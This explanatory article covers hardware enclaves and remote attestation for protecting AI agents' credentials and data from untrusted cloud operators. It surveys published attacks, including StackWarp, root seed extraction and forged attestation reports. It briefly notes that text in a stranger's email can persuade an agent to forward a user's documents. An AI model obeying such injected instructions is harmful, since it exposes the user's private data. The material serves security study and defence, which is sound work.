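# Hardware enclaves and remote attestation for AI agents on untrusted infrastructure

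## What it means not to trust the operator

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area of a machine that the processor isolates from the machine's own administrator. A program inside the enclave can work on data that the administrator cannot read. Enclaves usually come with remote attestation, which lets a distant party check a hardware-signed statement of what an enclave has loaded. Intel released its first enclave design in 2015, and Google, Microsoft and Tencent now rent out machines with similar features. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT managers in which 18 percent already used the technology in production and another 57 percent were testing it.

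One newer use is protecting AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps by calling tools, keeping memory and using credentials. For example, a user might give an agent the password to an email account and a folder of documents, and ask it to handle routine correspondence. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up what it needs in the folder, then drafts and sends a reply. It has to work while the user's laptop is shut, so it runs on rented machines. The operator is whoever runs those machines and has administrator or physical access to them. That may be a cloud company, a single employee, an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, or an AI system with the same access.

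### What an ordinary operator can do

Most rented machines are virtual machines. Several customers share one physical computer, and a program called the hypervisor divides it among them. In the usual arrangement, the hypervisor has complete read and write access to the memory and registers of every virtual machine on the computer (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

For the email agent, this means the operator can search the memory for the password. Encrypting the disk does not help, because the program must hold the password in readable form when it logs in. The operator can copy the documents and conversation history in the same way. It can also change the agent's code to send a copy of every reply to another address, or replace the model with a cheaper one or one that follows other instructions. The user sees only the replies and has no good way to notice.

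An operator who controls the machine also controls its messages and its clock. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who can delay or reorder an agent's work and replay or forge what it receives. For example, a letter from the user's lawyer may never arrive, or an invoice may arrive twice. The operator can also take a snapshot of the whole virtual machine and restore it later, which returns the agent to its state before it read a correction.

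Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. These make abuse less likely, but they do not reduce the administrator's power over the machine, and a customer cannot verify them from outside. Prompt filters and tool sandboxes do not stop a malicious administrator either. Forough and colleagues point out that such defences run entirely in software, so an adversary with more privilege than that software can bypass them. Enclave designers therefore plan for a hostile operator as the worst case, whatever they think of any particular cloud company.

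### Roles and the trust base

The example involves five parties. The user owns the mailbox and the documents. The agent developer writes the program around the model: its instructions, memory and connections to tools. The model provider trains the language model and sometimes runs it. The operator runs the machines, and the chip maker designs the processor and certifies its keys. Bodea and colleagues also count tool providers as a party, which here would be the mail service.

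One company can hold several of these roles. A developer who sells the email agent and runs it on its own servers is also the operator, so the user wants protection from the firm that wrote the code. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) distinguishes this case from that of a user who rents a machine to run their own program. The program's owner needs to know only that it runs unaltered. A customer of someone else's service also needs to know what the program does, because an unaltered program may be designed to keep a copy of every email.

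The trust base of a security claim (the "trusted computing base", or TCB, in the literature) is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. For the claim that nobody can take the password out of the agent's memory, the trust base on an ordinary rented machine includes the operator's staff, the host software (the firmware, operating system and hypervisor that the operator controls), the processor and the agent's own code. An enclave removes the host software from this list, but the customer must still trust the chip maker, and more now depends on it than before. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. Other claims have different trust bases. For example, whether the agent answers letters sensibly also depends on the model provider, with or without an enclave.

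### Two promises out of three

Security engineers divide a user's security goals into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The email agent has confidentiality if the operator cannot read its data, integrity if the operator cannot change its data or code without detection, and availability if it runs when the user needs it. Enclaves are designed to provide only confidentiality and integrity. The operator still assigns processor time and memory and can cut the power, which encryption cannot prevent. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) treats availability as out of scope for Intel's design, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) does the same for NVIDIA's.

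An operator who cannot read a message can still delay the agent's reply until a deadline has passed. An authenticated connection lets the agent recognise forged or repeated messages, but it cannot deliver messages that the operator has discarded. A user who needs the agent to keep running has to ensure that in another way, such as running a second copy with another operator or agreeing a contract with penalties.

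Discussions of privacy usually give integrity too little weight. An operator who could alter the agent's code would not need to break the memory encryption, because the altered code could send the documents out over the network. Gloria Z concludes from this that a user cannot have privacy without integrity.

### How the processor keeps host software out

A processor's main memory sits on separate chips, so data travels to it over wires outside the processor's package. Data in the registers and caches inside the package is unencrypted. SEV-SNP, AMD's design for virtual machines, encrypts data in the memory controller as it leaves the package. Asad and colleagues explain how the design keeps the encryption keys from the operator. A small separate processor on the same piece of silicon starts before the main cores. It generates a new key for each virtual machine with a hardware random-number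 generator and loads the key into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot use. Every memory request carries the number of the virtual machine that made it, and the controller uses that number to choose the key. A hypervisor that reads the email agent's memory gets ciphertext, and no privilege on the main cores lets it obtain the key.

Registers need to be encrypted too. Whenever a virtual machine pauses and hands control to the hypervisor, the processor saves the contents of the machine's registers to memory. The first version of AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines saved them in readable form, so the hypervisor could read a password that happened to be in a register. The second version encrypted them.

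Encryption alone does not stop tampering. The hypervisor controls which physical page of memory each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to, so it can restore an old page, swap two pages, or point two addresses at the same page without decrypting anything. Suppose the agent keeps a list of people it may send documents to, and the user removes a name. If the operator then restores an older copy of that page of memory, the name returns to the list and the agent cannot tell.

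SEV-SNP added an ownership table against this, the Reverse Map Table. The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. An entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at what address the page should appear to that machine, and whether the machine has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever the virtual machine uses a private page, and it also checks before the hypervisor writes to one, so a direct overwrite fails. That leaves the swap:

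1. The hypervisor prepares a different physical page and registers it in the table under the same owner and the same address. The instruction for this always clears the acceptance mark.
2. It redirects the address of the recipient list to the new page.
3. The agent reads the list. The processor finds no acceptance mark and raises a fault.
4. The operating system inside the virtual machine has already accepted that address once. Only a swap can explain the fault, and the correct response is to shut down.

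A read of private memory thus returns the value last written there or raises a fault, as long as the operating system inside the enclave accepts pages correctly. Only the virtual machine can mark a page as accepted, but if its operating system accepted the new page by mistake, the hypervisor could switch between the old and new pages at will. That operating system must therefore be trusted too.

Intel's TDX reaches a similar result with more software. According to Cheng and colleagues, a module signed by Intel manages protected memory in place of the hypervisor. The hypervisor still proposes pages, but the module admits them and checks them against its own table, the Physical Address Metadata Table. Encryption keys stay inside the encryption engine, and software can refer to them only by number. The hardware also keeps an owner bit for each 64-byte line of memory, and reading a protected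 line from outside returns zeros.

Network cards and disks normally cannot access the enclave's private memory. To send data, the agent must copy it into shared memory, which the operator can read, so the agent's software has to encrypt it first. For the mail connection, TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, is enough, provided the encrypted session ends inside the enclave and not in a helper program run by the operator.

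### What each design leaves in the trust base

SGX, Intel's 2015 design, protects only selected parts of one application. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes its aim as integrity and confidentiality on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's GPU mode extends a confidential virtual machine to include the graphics processor that runs the model.

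| Design | What it encloses | What stays in the trust base | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected code and data of one application | Processor and its microcode; Intel's attestation software; the enclosed code | The rest of the application; the GPU |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Processor; Intel's signed module and loaders; Intel's attestation software and certificate service; everything installed in the virtual machine | Devices, in the first version |
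| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Processor; firmware of its security processor; AMD's key management and certificate service; everything installed in the virtual machine | Devices, unless they support a newer protected mode |
| NVIDIA H100 confidential mode | A region of GPU memory | The whole trust base of the confidential virtual machine; the GPU and its firmware; NVIDIA's driver and certificate services | The link between processor and GPU, which carries encrypted data |

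SGX has the smallest trust base, which excludes the operating system. An SGX enclave could hold the email password and the code that logs in. But the developer would have to split the agent in two, and protected memory is too scarce for a large model. An operator who controls the unprotected half could also use the enclave to fetch and send mail without learning the password. Forough and colleagues judge SGX best suited to especially sensitive components rather than whole agents.

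A confidential virtual machine avoids the split, since the developer can move the entire agent inside with few changes. The developer must then trust the operating system, every library and the agent framework, and a flaw in any of them may expose the password. Intel publishes the source code for its module, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers must still trust that the signed version matches the source they reviewed. AMD's design allows some subdivision within a virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues use it to run agents at a lower privilege level than the software that supervises them, so that one compromised agent does not expose the rest.

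Neither kind of enclave protects the GPU by itself. The model has to process the user's letters in GPU memory, where the operator of an ordinary machine could read them. NVIDIA introduced a protected mode with the H100 but documents little of its design, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of it by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different channels. The driver then places encrypted data in a shared buffer, and the GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The decrypted data is protected by a firewall against the host and by the difficulty of probing memory chips in the same package as the GPU.

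Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the GPU's entire 16-megabyte space of control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. With protection on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values. Nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether those fields are harmless, because the company does not publish what they do, and the researchers have asked it to disclose this. Most of the firmware is also closed, so H100 customers must trust much of the code without being able to read it, whereas Intel publishes the source of its TDX module.

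In Gu and colleagues' set-up, confidential computing on the H100 could protect only one GPU at a time, and the largest models need many. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA calls this the third generation of its confidential computing. Encrypting these connections removes a practical obstacle to running a large model wholly inside the boundary, but it means trusting more NVIDIA hardware.

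### Why not cryptography alone

Two cryptographic methods would keep data confidential without requiring trust in the chip maker. Under homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the prompt, the operator's machine computes on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the answer. In multi-party computation, several machines each hold a share of the data and exchange messages at every step, and secrecy usually depends on their owners not colluding. Both are far too slow for large models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366.4 seconds on one H100 to pass a prompt of 128 tokens (about a hundred words) through a model with 8 billion parameters. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 for a similar task and 25.3 seconds on eight. Progress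 is quick at this size but has not carried over to larger models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems and found that the largest model under full cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. For a model of 70 billion, it projects between two minutes and several hours per token, against tens of milliseconds without protection. Even at two minutes per token, the email agent would need more than six hours to write a reply of 200 tokens, and that leaves out some 1.4 terabytes of key material for each pass. Enclaves add far less overhead, below 7 percent in benchmarks cited by *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

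This approach has two obstacles besides speed. Fan and colleagues assume an operator who follows the protocol and only tries to learn from the data the server handles, so their guarantee does not cover one who alters the computation. And because only the user's device can decrypt a result, an agent built this way would have to go back to that device before each tool call and could not, for example, answer email while the user's laptop was shut.

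### The argument in six premises

The argument for enclaves is that the operator of the email agent cannot read the user's password and documents, or change what the agent does with them without being noticed. The most the operator can do is stop the agent. This conclusion holds only if all six of its premises are true.

1. **Isolation holds against host software.** The encryption and the ownership tables must work as designed. They must also not be undone by side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory access, power use or other effects of a computation. The published threat models for Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP largely leave side channels out, so the premise asks for more than the chip makers promise.

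2. **Isolation holds against people who can touch the machine, or somebody can exclude such people.** AMD's threat model leaves out invasive physical attacks. Asad and colleagues draw out the odd consequence: the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building, and the customer must distrust it in the one role and trust it in the other.

3. **The user is connected to the machine that was attested.** A genuine report from a sound machine is worthless if the password then travels to a different one.

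4. **The measurement covers everything that decides behaviour.** The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. If the agent fetches its instructions or its model after launch and nothing checks them, the operator can change them and the fingerprint stays the same.

5. **The measured code does what the user needs.** A fingerprint identifies a program without showing that the program is any good, and a program with a back door has a perfectly valid one. Even honest code may fail here. A stranger's email can contain text that persuades the model to forward the documents, and the enclave will carry out that plan faithfully.

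6. **The parts of the agent that matter lie inside the boundary.** Gloria Z gives the example of a personal agent in a rented enclave that sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude over the internet. The cloud company cannot read those prompts, but Anthropic can.

Forough and colleagues state four assumptions that overlap with these six premises: the hardware meets its specification, the measured code is the code the relying party means to trust, standard cryptography is sound, and whoever checks the attestation report does so correctly. They treat invasive physical attacks as a residual risk, and data that leaves the enclave as out of scope. Both exclusions are reasonable for a survey of the technology, but a user about to hand over an email password cannot make them, because a technician with a probe or a model service outside the enclave would expose the same emails as a broken processor.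 Of the four assumptions, only the soundness of standard cryptography is not among the six premises. Every design here relies on it, and so does the mail connection of a user who runs the agent at home.

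## How remote attestation works and what a valid report says

An operator who wants the email password has no need to break an enclave if it can get away with not starting one. It could run the agent on an ordinary virtual machine and tell the user otherwise, or start a genuine enclave with an altered copy of the agent inside. Remote attestation lets the user test for both before sending the password:

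1. The operator's host software loads the agent into a new enclave, and the hardware hashes what it loads. The hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier, here a program on the user's laptop, sends the agent a fresh random number.
3. The agent passes that number to the hardware, together with other data of its choosing. The hardware puts both into an attestation report along with the measurement and the version of its own firmware, and signs the report.
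4. The verifier follows the signature through a chain of certificates to the chip maker and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. If everything matches, the laptop sends the password.

### Who plays which role

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a common vocabulary for this procedure. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, divide the work among roles, which fall to these parties in the example:

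| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The rented machine with the agent's enclave |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign correctly | The chip maker, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to expect | The agent developer, who publishes the measurement |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | A program on the user's laptop |
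| Relying party | Acts on the result | The user, who sends the password or withholds it |

The attestation report is the evidence. One component of the attester measures another, and the two must be separate so that a program cannot forge evidence about itself. On AMD's chips, the security processor measures the virtual machine and holds the signing key.

One party can take several roles, as the user's laptop does here. The verifier may also be an outside service. In the IETF document's passport model, the agent sends its report to a verifier once and then shows the signed result to anyone who asks. The mail service could require such a result before letting the agent log in, without having to understand AMD's report format. It would have to trust the verifier instead, and a verifier run by the operator would be worthless. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier can first prove its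 own state by attestation, but someone must then verify that attestation too.

The reference values deserve as much suspicion as the verifier. Few users can tell whether a 384-bit hash is correct, so they rely on someone else for the expected value. If it comes from a developer who also runs the servers, it gives assurance only if the user, or someone the user trusts, can inspect the source code and rebuild the same program from it.

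### How the hardware computes the measurement

On SEV-SNP the hypervisor hands over the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time. For each page the security processor makes a record and hashes it with SHA-384, a standard hash function:

*new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)*

The measurement is the digest after the last page. Each step includes the result of the previous one, so loading the same pages in another order or at other addresses gives a different value, as Asad and colleagues note. Changing a single byte also changes the measurement.

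In a typical Linux machine, these pages hold the virtual firmware, the kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. Suppose the developer puts the email agent in that initial file system. If the operator adds a line that copies every reply to another address, the measurement changes. The same edit would not change the measurement if the agent were on a disk that the machine opened after launch without checking it. In either case, the image must not contain the password, because the operator has access to the image before the enclave exists.

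A verifier discovers a wrong measurement only when it reads the report, and by then the altered agent may have been running for some time. AMD's optional identity block can stop such an agent from starting. The program's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the security processor aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs. The report then includes a hash of the owner's signing key, so a verifier can accept any program approved with that key without keeping a list of every legitimate measurement. This makes updates easier, but it also lets whoever holds the key change the program without asking the user. The identity block therefore suits a developer checking its own agent better than a user checking a developer's agent.

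### What goes into the report

The agent can ask for a report at any time. Its request travels to the security processor through the hypervisor, encrypted with a key that the security processor placed in the virtual machine's memory at launch. The hypervisor can delay or discard the request but cannot read or alter it.

The report is about a kilobyte long. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes its fields and the questions a verifier should ask about them. Some fields record settings, which matter as much as the measurement. The policy field records whether the operator may use debugging commands, one of which decrypts the virtual machine's memory. A report could have a valid signature and the expected measurement while the operator used that command to read a password. Other fields record whether the processor runs two threads on each core, which opens more side channels, and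 whether the machine completed a start-up check for memory chips that misreport their size.

The program can fill a further 64 bytes with any data, which the firmware copies into the report without interpreting. Programs commonly use this field to include a public key or a random number from the verifier, and the email agent needs both. It creates a key pair for its encrypted connection, hashes the public key together with the verifier's random number, and puts the hash in the field. The laptop already has the number and receives the public key, so it can compute the same hash. A match ties the connection's key to the measured program, but the connection may still be insecure if an operator relays connections or steals the private key.

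The random number prevents the operator from recording a report from an honest enclave, shutting that enclave down and presenting the recording later. A signed timestamp would serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many enclaves have no clock they can trust. The random number proves only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the number; the hardware took the measurement itself at launch, perhaps weeks earlier.

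### How the verifier checks it

Before relying on the signature, the laptop verifying the report must check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. AMD has a root key for each product line, which certifies an intermediate key, which certifies each chip's attestation key. AMD's server generates the certificate for a chip's attestation key on request. The certificate lists the chip's number and firmware versions and is valid for seven years. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines its format. The laptop reads the chip's number and versions from the report, downloads the matching certificate, and checks every signature up to the root, as well as AMD's list of revoked certificates. It should hold its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one.

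AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with an alternative key that does not reveal which chip produced them. The operator can turn signing off, too. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes a setting that makes the firmware write zeros where the signature should be. A verifier has to treat such a report as a failure.

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced the report, but the operator can also get signed reports for its own programs. The laptop must therefore also compare the measurement, the policy, the firmware versions and the 64 bytes with the values it expects. Asad and colleagues warn in particular against skipping the check of the 64 bytes, because an old or misdirected report would then pass.

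Other makers sign reports differently. On Intel TDX, a separate Intel enclave on the same machine signs the report with a key that Intel certifies (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). NVIDIA's GPU signs its own report with a key it derives at start-up. Software inside the confidential virtual machine checks that report, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads the expected measurements from NVIDIA. NVIDIA is thus both endorser and reference value provider, so customers have to trust it about what the GPU's firmware should be. The email agent needs checks of both the virtual machine and the GPU if its model runs on such a GPU. The laptop can check the virtual machine and leave the GPU check to the measured code inside it, provided that code refuses to work with a GPU that fails.

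### The inference in symbols

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, give a formal version. A prover runs a public program *f* in an enclave on a public input *x* and, optionally, a secret input *s*. The program returns the output *r* and obtains a signed report *σ*:

- *r = f(x, s)*
- *m* = the measurement of *f*
- *d = Hash(x, r)*, the commitment, which *f* computes and passes to the hardware
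- *σ* = the hardware's signature over *(m, d)*, together with those two values

For the email agent, *x* could be the instruction to decline an invitation, *s* the password and documents, and *r* the text of the reply. The verifier receives *x*, *r* and *σ*. It checks the signature's certificate chain, checks that *m* is the measurement of the published *f*, and hashes *x* and *r* to see whether it gets *d*. If all three checks succeed, it may infer, without seeing *s*, that *f* ran in an enclave, took *x* as input and returned *r*.

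The verifier can believe that *d* describes the real input and output because the published code of *f* computes it that way, and *m* shows that this code was loaded. The hardware does not check that *d* matches the conversation. It received only a hash and would have signed the hash of anything else, so somebody who could make *f* run other instructions could obtain a valid signature on a false pair. Jin and colleagues see this danger in the secret input *s*, which in their system is the developer's private agent. The hardware does not measure *s*, and they suggest restricting it to text that *f* never executes.

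The inference rests on these assumptions:

- Nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash.
- Only genuine hardware can use the attestation key, and the chip maker certifies no other keys.
- The hardware measured *f* correctly and has kept everyone else out of the enclave since.
- The verifier has the right root key and the right value of *m*, and makes all the comparisons.
- The code of *f* computes *d* as its readers believe, and nobody took control of *f* before it did so.

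Even a user who accepts all five cannot conclude that *r* is a sensible reply, or that no copy of the documents went elsewhere unless they have read *f*. The formula also leaves out the random number, so if a user sends the same instruction twice, the operator could return the first reply and its report again. Including a new random number in the 64 bytes for each request prevents this.

Jin and colleagues tested the three comparisons by changing a line of the measured program in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. The verifier caught every change. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5, which is fast enough for an agent to produce one for every reply. The trials show that the implementation makes its comparisons correctly, but they don't test the five assumptions. One of these is especially strong here because the experiments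 used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's own hypervisor takes the measurement and the certificate chain ends at Amazon. This set-up can protect a user from a dishonest developer who rents Amazon's machines, but the user still has to trust Amazon.

### Signing keys that change with the firmware

The firmware version in the report needs its own protection. AMD releases updates to fix flaws in the security processor's firmware, but the operator decides what to install and may prefer a flawed version. In AMD's designs before SEV-SNP, each chip signed reports with one fixed key, and a field in the report gave the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could install old firmware, extract the key through one of its flaws, and then sign reports with any version in that field.

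SEV-SNP derives a different key for each version. Every chip has a secret root seed. When the machine starts, code in the chip's read-only memory hashes the seed again and again, counting down from version 255:

*T₂₅₅ = root seed*, and *Tᵢ₋₁ = Hash(Tᵢ)*

The signing key for version *v* depends on *Tᵥ*, the seed hashed 255 − *v* times. The start-up code erases the values for all newer versions and locks the seed before it hands control to the firmware.

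Suppose version 3 has a flaw that version 5 fixes. *T₅* is the seed hashed 250 times and *T₃* is the seed hashed 252 times. Anyone who has *T₅* can hash it twice to get *T₃*. To get from *T₃* to *T₅*, an attacker would have to run the hash function backwards, and no one knows a practical way to do that.

If the operator of the email agent installs version 3 and exploits the flaw, it can take every secret the firmware holds. The operator could then forge a report that lists version 5, but the signature would not match this chip's certificate for version 5, which the laptop downloads. A report that lists the true version, 3, would have a valid signature, but a laptop that requires version 5 would reject it. A valid signature for version 5 therefore shows that the chip had firmware at version 5 or later. The actual derivation repeats this chain for each layer of updatable software (the bootloader,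 the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode) because each has its own version number.

Newer firmware can compute the older keys by design because, according to AMD, secrets tied to an earlier version have to carry over to the current one. This also allows trial updates. If the operator installs version 5 over version 3 on trial, the firmware records 5 as the current version and 3 as the committed one, and signs with a key no newer than the committed version. Once the operator commits to version 5, the firmware can sign with that version's key and is meant to refuse a return to version 3. A user who insists on version 5 may therefore have to reject an honest operator during the trial, which seems reasonable because a dishonest operator cannot evade the same rule.

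The scheme depends on keeping the root seed secret, but Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone.

### Handing over the password

A report protects a secret only if the secret's owner withholds it until the report has passed the checks. The email agent therefore starts without a password. It creates a key pair, obtains a report, and sends the public key and the report to the laptop. If the checks pass, the laptop sends the password over a connection secured with that key. If the operator has launched an altered agent, the checks fail and the laptop doesn't send the password, so the agent can run but can't open the mailbox.

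This works while the user is present, but the agent has to run while the laptop is shut, and rented machines restart. A restarted enclave has lost everything in its memory and must attest again, possibly when the user is unavailable. The usual solution is a key broker, a service that stores the secrets and a policy on which programs may receive them. The broker can also run in an enclave, so that the user can check its report before trusting it.

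The same method protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Birkholz and colleagues include this among their standard uses of attestation, and Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a version for a company that licenses a model to a customer:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights and gives the encrypted file to the customer.
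2. It gives the key to a broker, along with a policy naming the exact program that may use it.
3. The program starts in an enclave on the customer's machine and sends the broker a report.
4. If the report satisfies the policy, the broker releases the key, and the program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

A customer who starts a different program, or the same program with different settings, has the encrypted file but can't get the key to decrypt it. In the email example, the operator's disk can hold the user's documents in encrypted form, with the key available only to the approved program running with the approved settings.

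When programs share an enclave, the policy has to identify the individual program. Confidential AI runs its customers' programs on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many machines, and each of its enclaves contains a whole server that starts programs as they arrive. The measurement is taken when the server launches, before any of these programs exist, so it is the same for all of them. A broker that checked only the measurement would give the email password to any program on the server that requested it, so the company had to add a separate identity for each program.

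Schambach and colleagues found a similar gap, in that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore releases secrets only after the virtual machine, the GPU and the application have each passed attestation. A module in the machine's kernel hashes the running application and signs the result. EnclaveX also disables the kernel's memory-dumping functions. In tests on an NVIDIA H200, these additions did not measurably reduce speed, but the underlying confidential mode lowered a small model's throughput by between 35 and 63 percent compared with an unprotected machine. The loss was largest when the model handled one request at a time. Other benchmarks found a loss of less than 7 percent, so the slowdown evidently depends a great deal on the hardware and the workload.

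Once a secret has been shared, a later check can't undo the disclosure. If AMD announces next month that the firmware behind last week's report had a flaw, a user can change the exposed email password and hope that nobody has used it, but a company whose model weights leaked has no similar remedy.

### What a valid report states and what it does not

Asad and colleagues list what a report proves and what people should not infer from it. The table below extends their list with location and custody, which matter to anyone who distrusts the operator. It assumes the verifier has made every comparison described above.

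| A valid report states | It does not state |
|---|---|
| A chip that its maker certified signed the report | Where that chip is |
| Which chip signed, unless the cloud company uses a key that hides this | Who has custody of the chip, or whether anyone has attached equipment to it |
| The minimum firmware version behind the signing key | That this version has no undiscovered flaws and leaks nothing through side channels |
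| The hash of what the enclave contained at launch | Everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, such as instructions or a model that it fetched after launch |
| The identity of the program, once the hash matches a published one | That the program behaves well or does what its developer advertises |
| The 64 bytes that the program supplied | That those bytes are true, or that nobody else holds the connection's private key |
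| The protection settings, such as whether debugging is off | That the tools and outside services the agent calls have any protection |
| That the hardware signed after the verifier chose its random number | That nobody has compromised the program since launch, or will do so later |

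## Attacks by whoever controls the host software

The argument for enclaves depends on the processor keeping host software out. Attacks on this isolation matter most because an operator can mount them without physical access to the machine, and most need only administrator rights. They are also easy to repeat, since a program that works on one server should work on others with the same processor and firmware.

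The table lists the main cases since 2018. Its earlier dates come from a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security engineering. The third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, code-named Milan, was the first with SEV-SNP. The fourth and fifth generations followed in 2022 and 2024.

| Year | Attack | Access needed | Result | Hardware | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Software on the machine | Read enclave memory and attestation keys | Intel SGX | Microcode |
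| 2019 | Plundervolt | Administrator | Caused errors inside enclaves that revealed keys | Intel SGX | Microcode and BIOS |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Administrator | Read enclave keys; exposed the master key of Secret Network | Intel SGX | Microcode |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | Hypervisor | Undid a virtual machine's recent writes to memory | AMD SEV-SNP | Microcode |
| 2024 | Heckler | Hypervisor | Bypassed login checks inside a virtual machine | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX | Changes to Linux |
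| 2025 | RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Read and wrote memory; forged reports | EPYC, third to fifth generation | Firmware |
| 2026 | StackWarp | Hypervisor | Took over programs; recovered a private key | EPYC, third to fifth | Microcode, 2025 |
| 2026 | Fabricked | Host software | Read and wrote memory; forged reports | EPYC, third to fifth | Firmware, 2025 |
| 2026 | Root seed extraction | Host software | Forged reports for any firmware version | EPYC, third | None for the seed |
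| 2026 | BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Forged reports; switched on debugging | EPYC, fourth and fifth | Firmware, 2025 |
| 2026 | Staleus | Hypervisor | Read and wrote memory | EPYC, fourth and fifth | Firmware, 2025 |
| 2026 | Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Read and wrote memory; forged reports | EPYC, fifth; third and fourth possibly | Firmware, 2026 |
| 2026 | SKYFALL | Hypervisor | Read register contents and a disk key | EPYC | Microcode, 2026 |

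Until 2022 researchers mostly attacked SGX. Since then they have concentrated on confidential virtual machines, especially AMD's. Unmitigated Risk attributes the long record of attacks to cloud companies adopting SGX for servers that strangers share, when Intel had designed it for tasks such as copy protection on single-user home computers. This explains much of SGX's record but less about the attacks of 2026, because AMD designed SEV-SNP for the cloud and assumed a hostile hypervisor from the start.

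### StackWarp

*StackWarp*, published in January 2026 by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for computer security, describes how a hypervisor can corrupt the stack pointer of a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The stack pointer is the register that marks where a program keeps its current working data. The attack was possible because AMD had failed to block the hypervisor from changing an internal processor setting. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers reconstructed a 2048-bit RSA private key, got past the password check of OpenSSH (a common program for remote logins), bypassed the password prompt for administrator commands, and ran code in the virtual machine's kernel. If the email agent's machine accepts remote logins, an operator who got past the OpenSSH check could log in and open the user's folder.

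AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-29943 and lists the third, fourth and fifth generations as affected. AMD had released microcode against it by July 2025. It rates the severity at 3.2 on a ten-point scale (4.6 on a newer version of the scale) and lists no loss of confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with the theft of a private key. AMD presumably scored only the immediate effect, a corrupted register, and not what an attacker can do next. Its scores for Fabricked and Staleus have the same gap. A user who ranked flaws by severity score would put some of the worst of the year near the bottom.

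According to AMD, the attack affects a virtual machine running on the neighbouring thread of the same processor core. A cautious user can refuse machines whose attestation report shows two threads per core, but will then have fewer machines to choose from.

SecurityWeek considered such an attack unlikely in the wild because it requires a rogue employee or a sophisticated intruder. That may be right for most cloud customers, but it offers little reassurance to those who chose an enclave to avoid having to trust the operator.

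### Extracting the root seed

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed behind AMD's signing keys from a Milan processor, the EPYC 7413, in two steps. The first, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how the chip's read-only start-up code decrypts firmware and lets the attacker run code on the security processor. AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin but gave no technical details. The second, BadFuse, works because AMD protected the fuses that store the seed against reading but not against writing.

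The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the motherboard's firmware chip, but no special equipment. Administrators can rewrite the chip remotely through a server's management controller, as Shen and Qin did. In AMD's published threat model for SEV-SNP, the operator has both powers.

Anyone with the seed can compute the chip's signing key for every firmware version. An operator who has it could run an altered copy of the email agent on an ordinary virtual machine and sign a report containing the expected measurement, the newest version number and the random number from the user's laptop. AMD's server would supply a matching certificate, and the report would pass every check described in the previous section.

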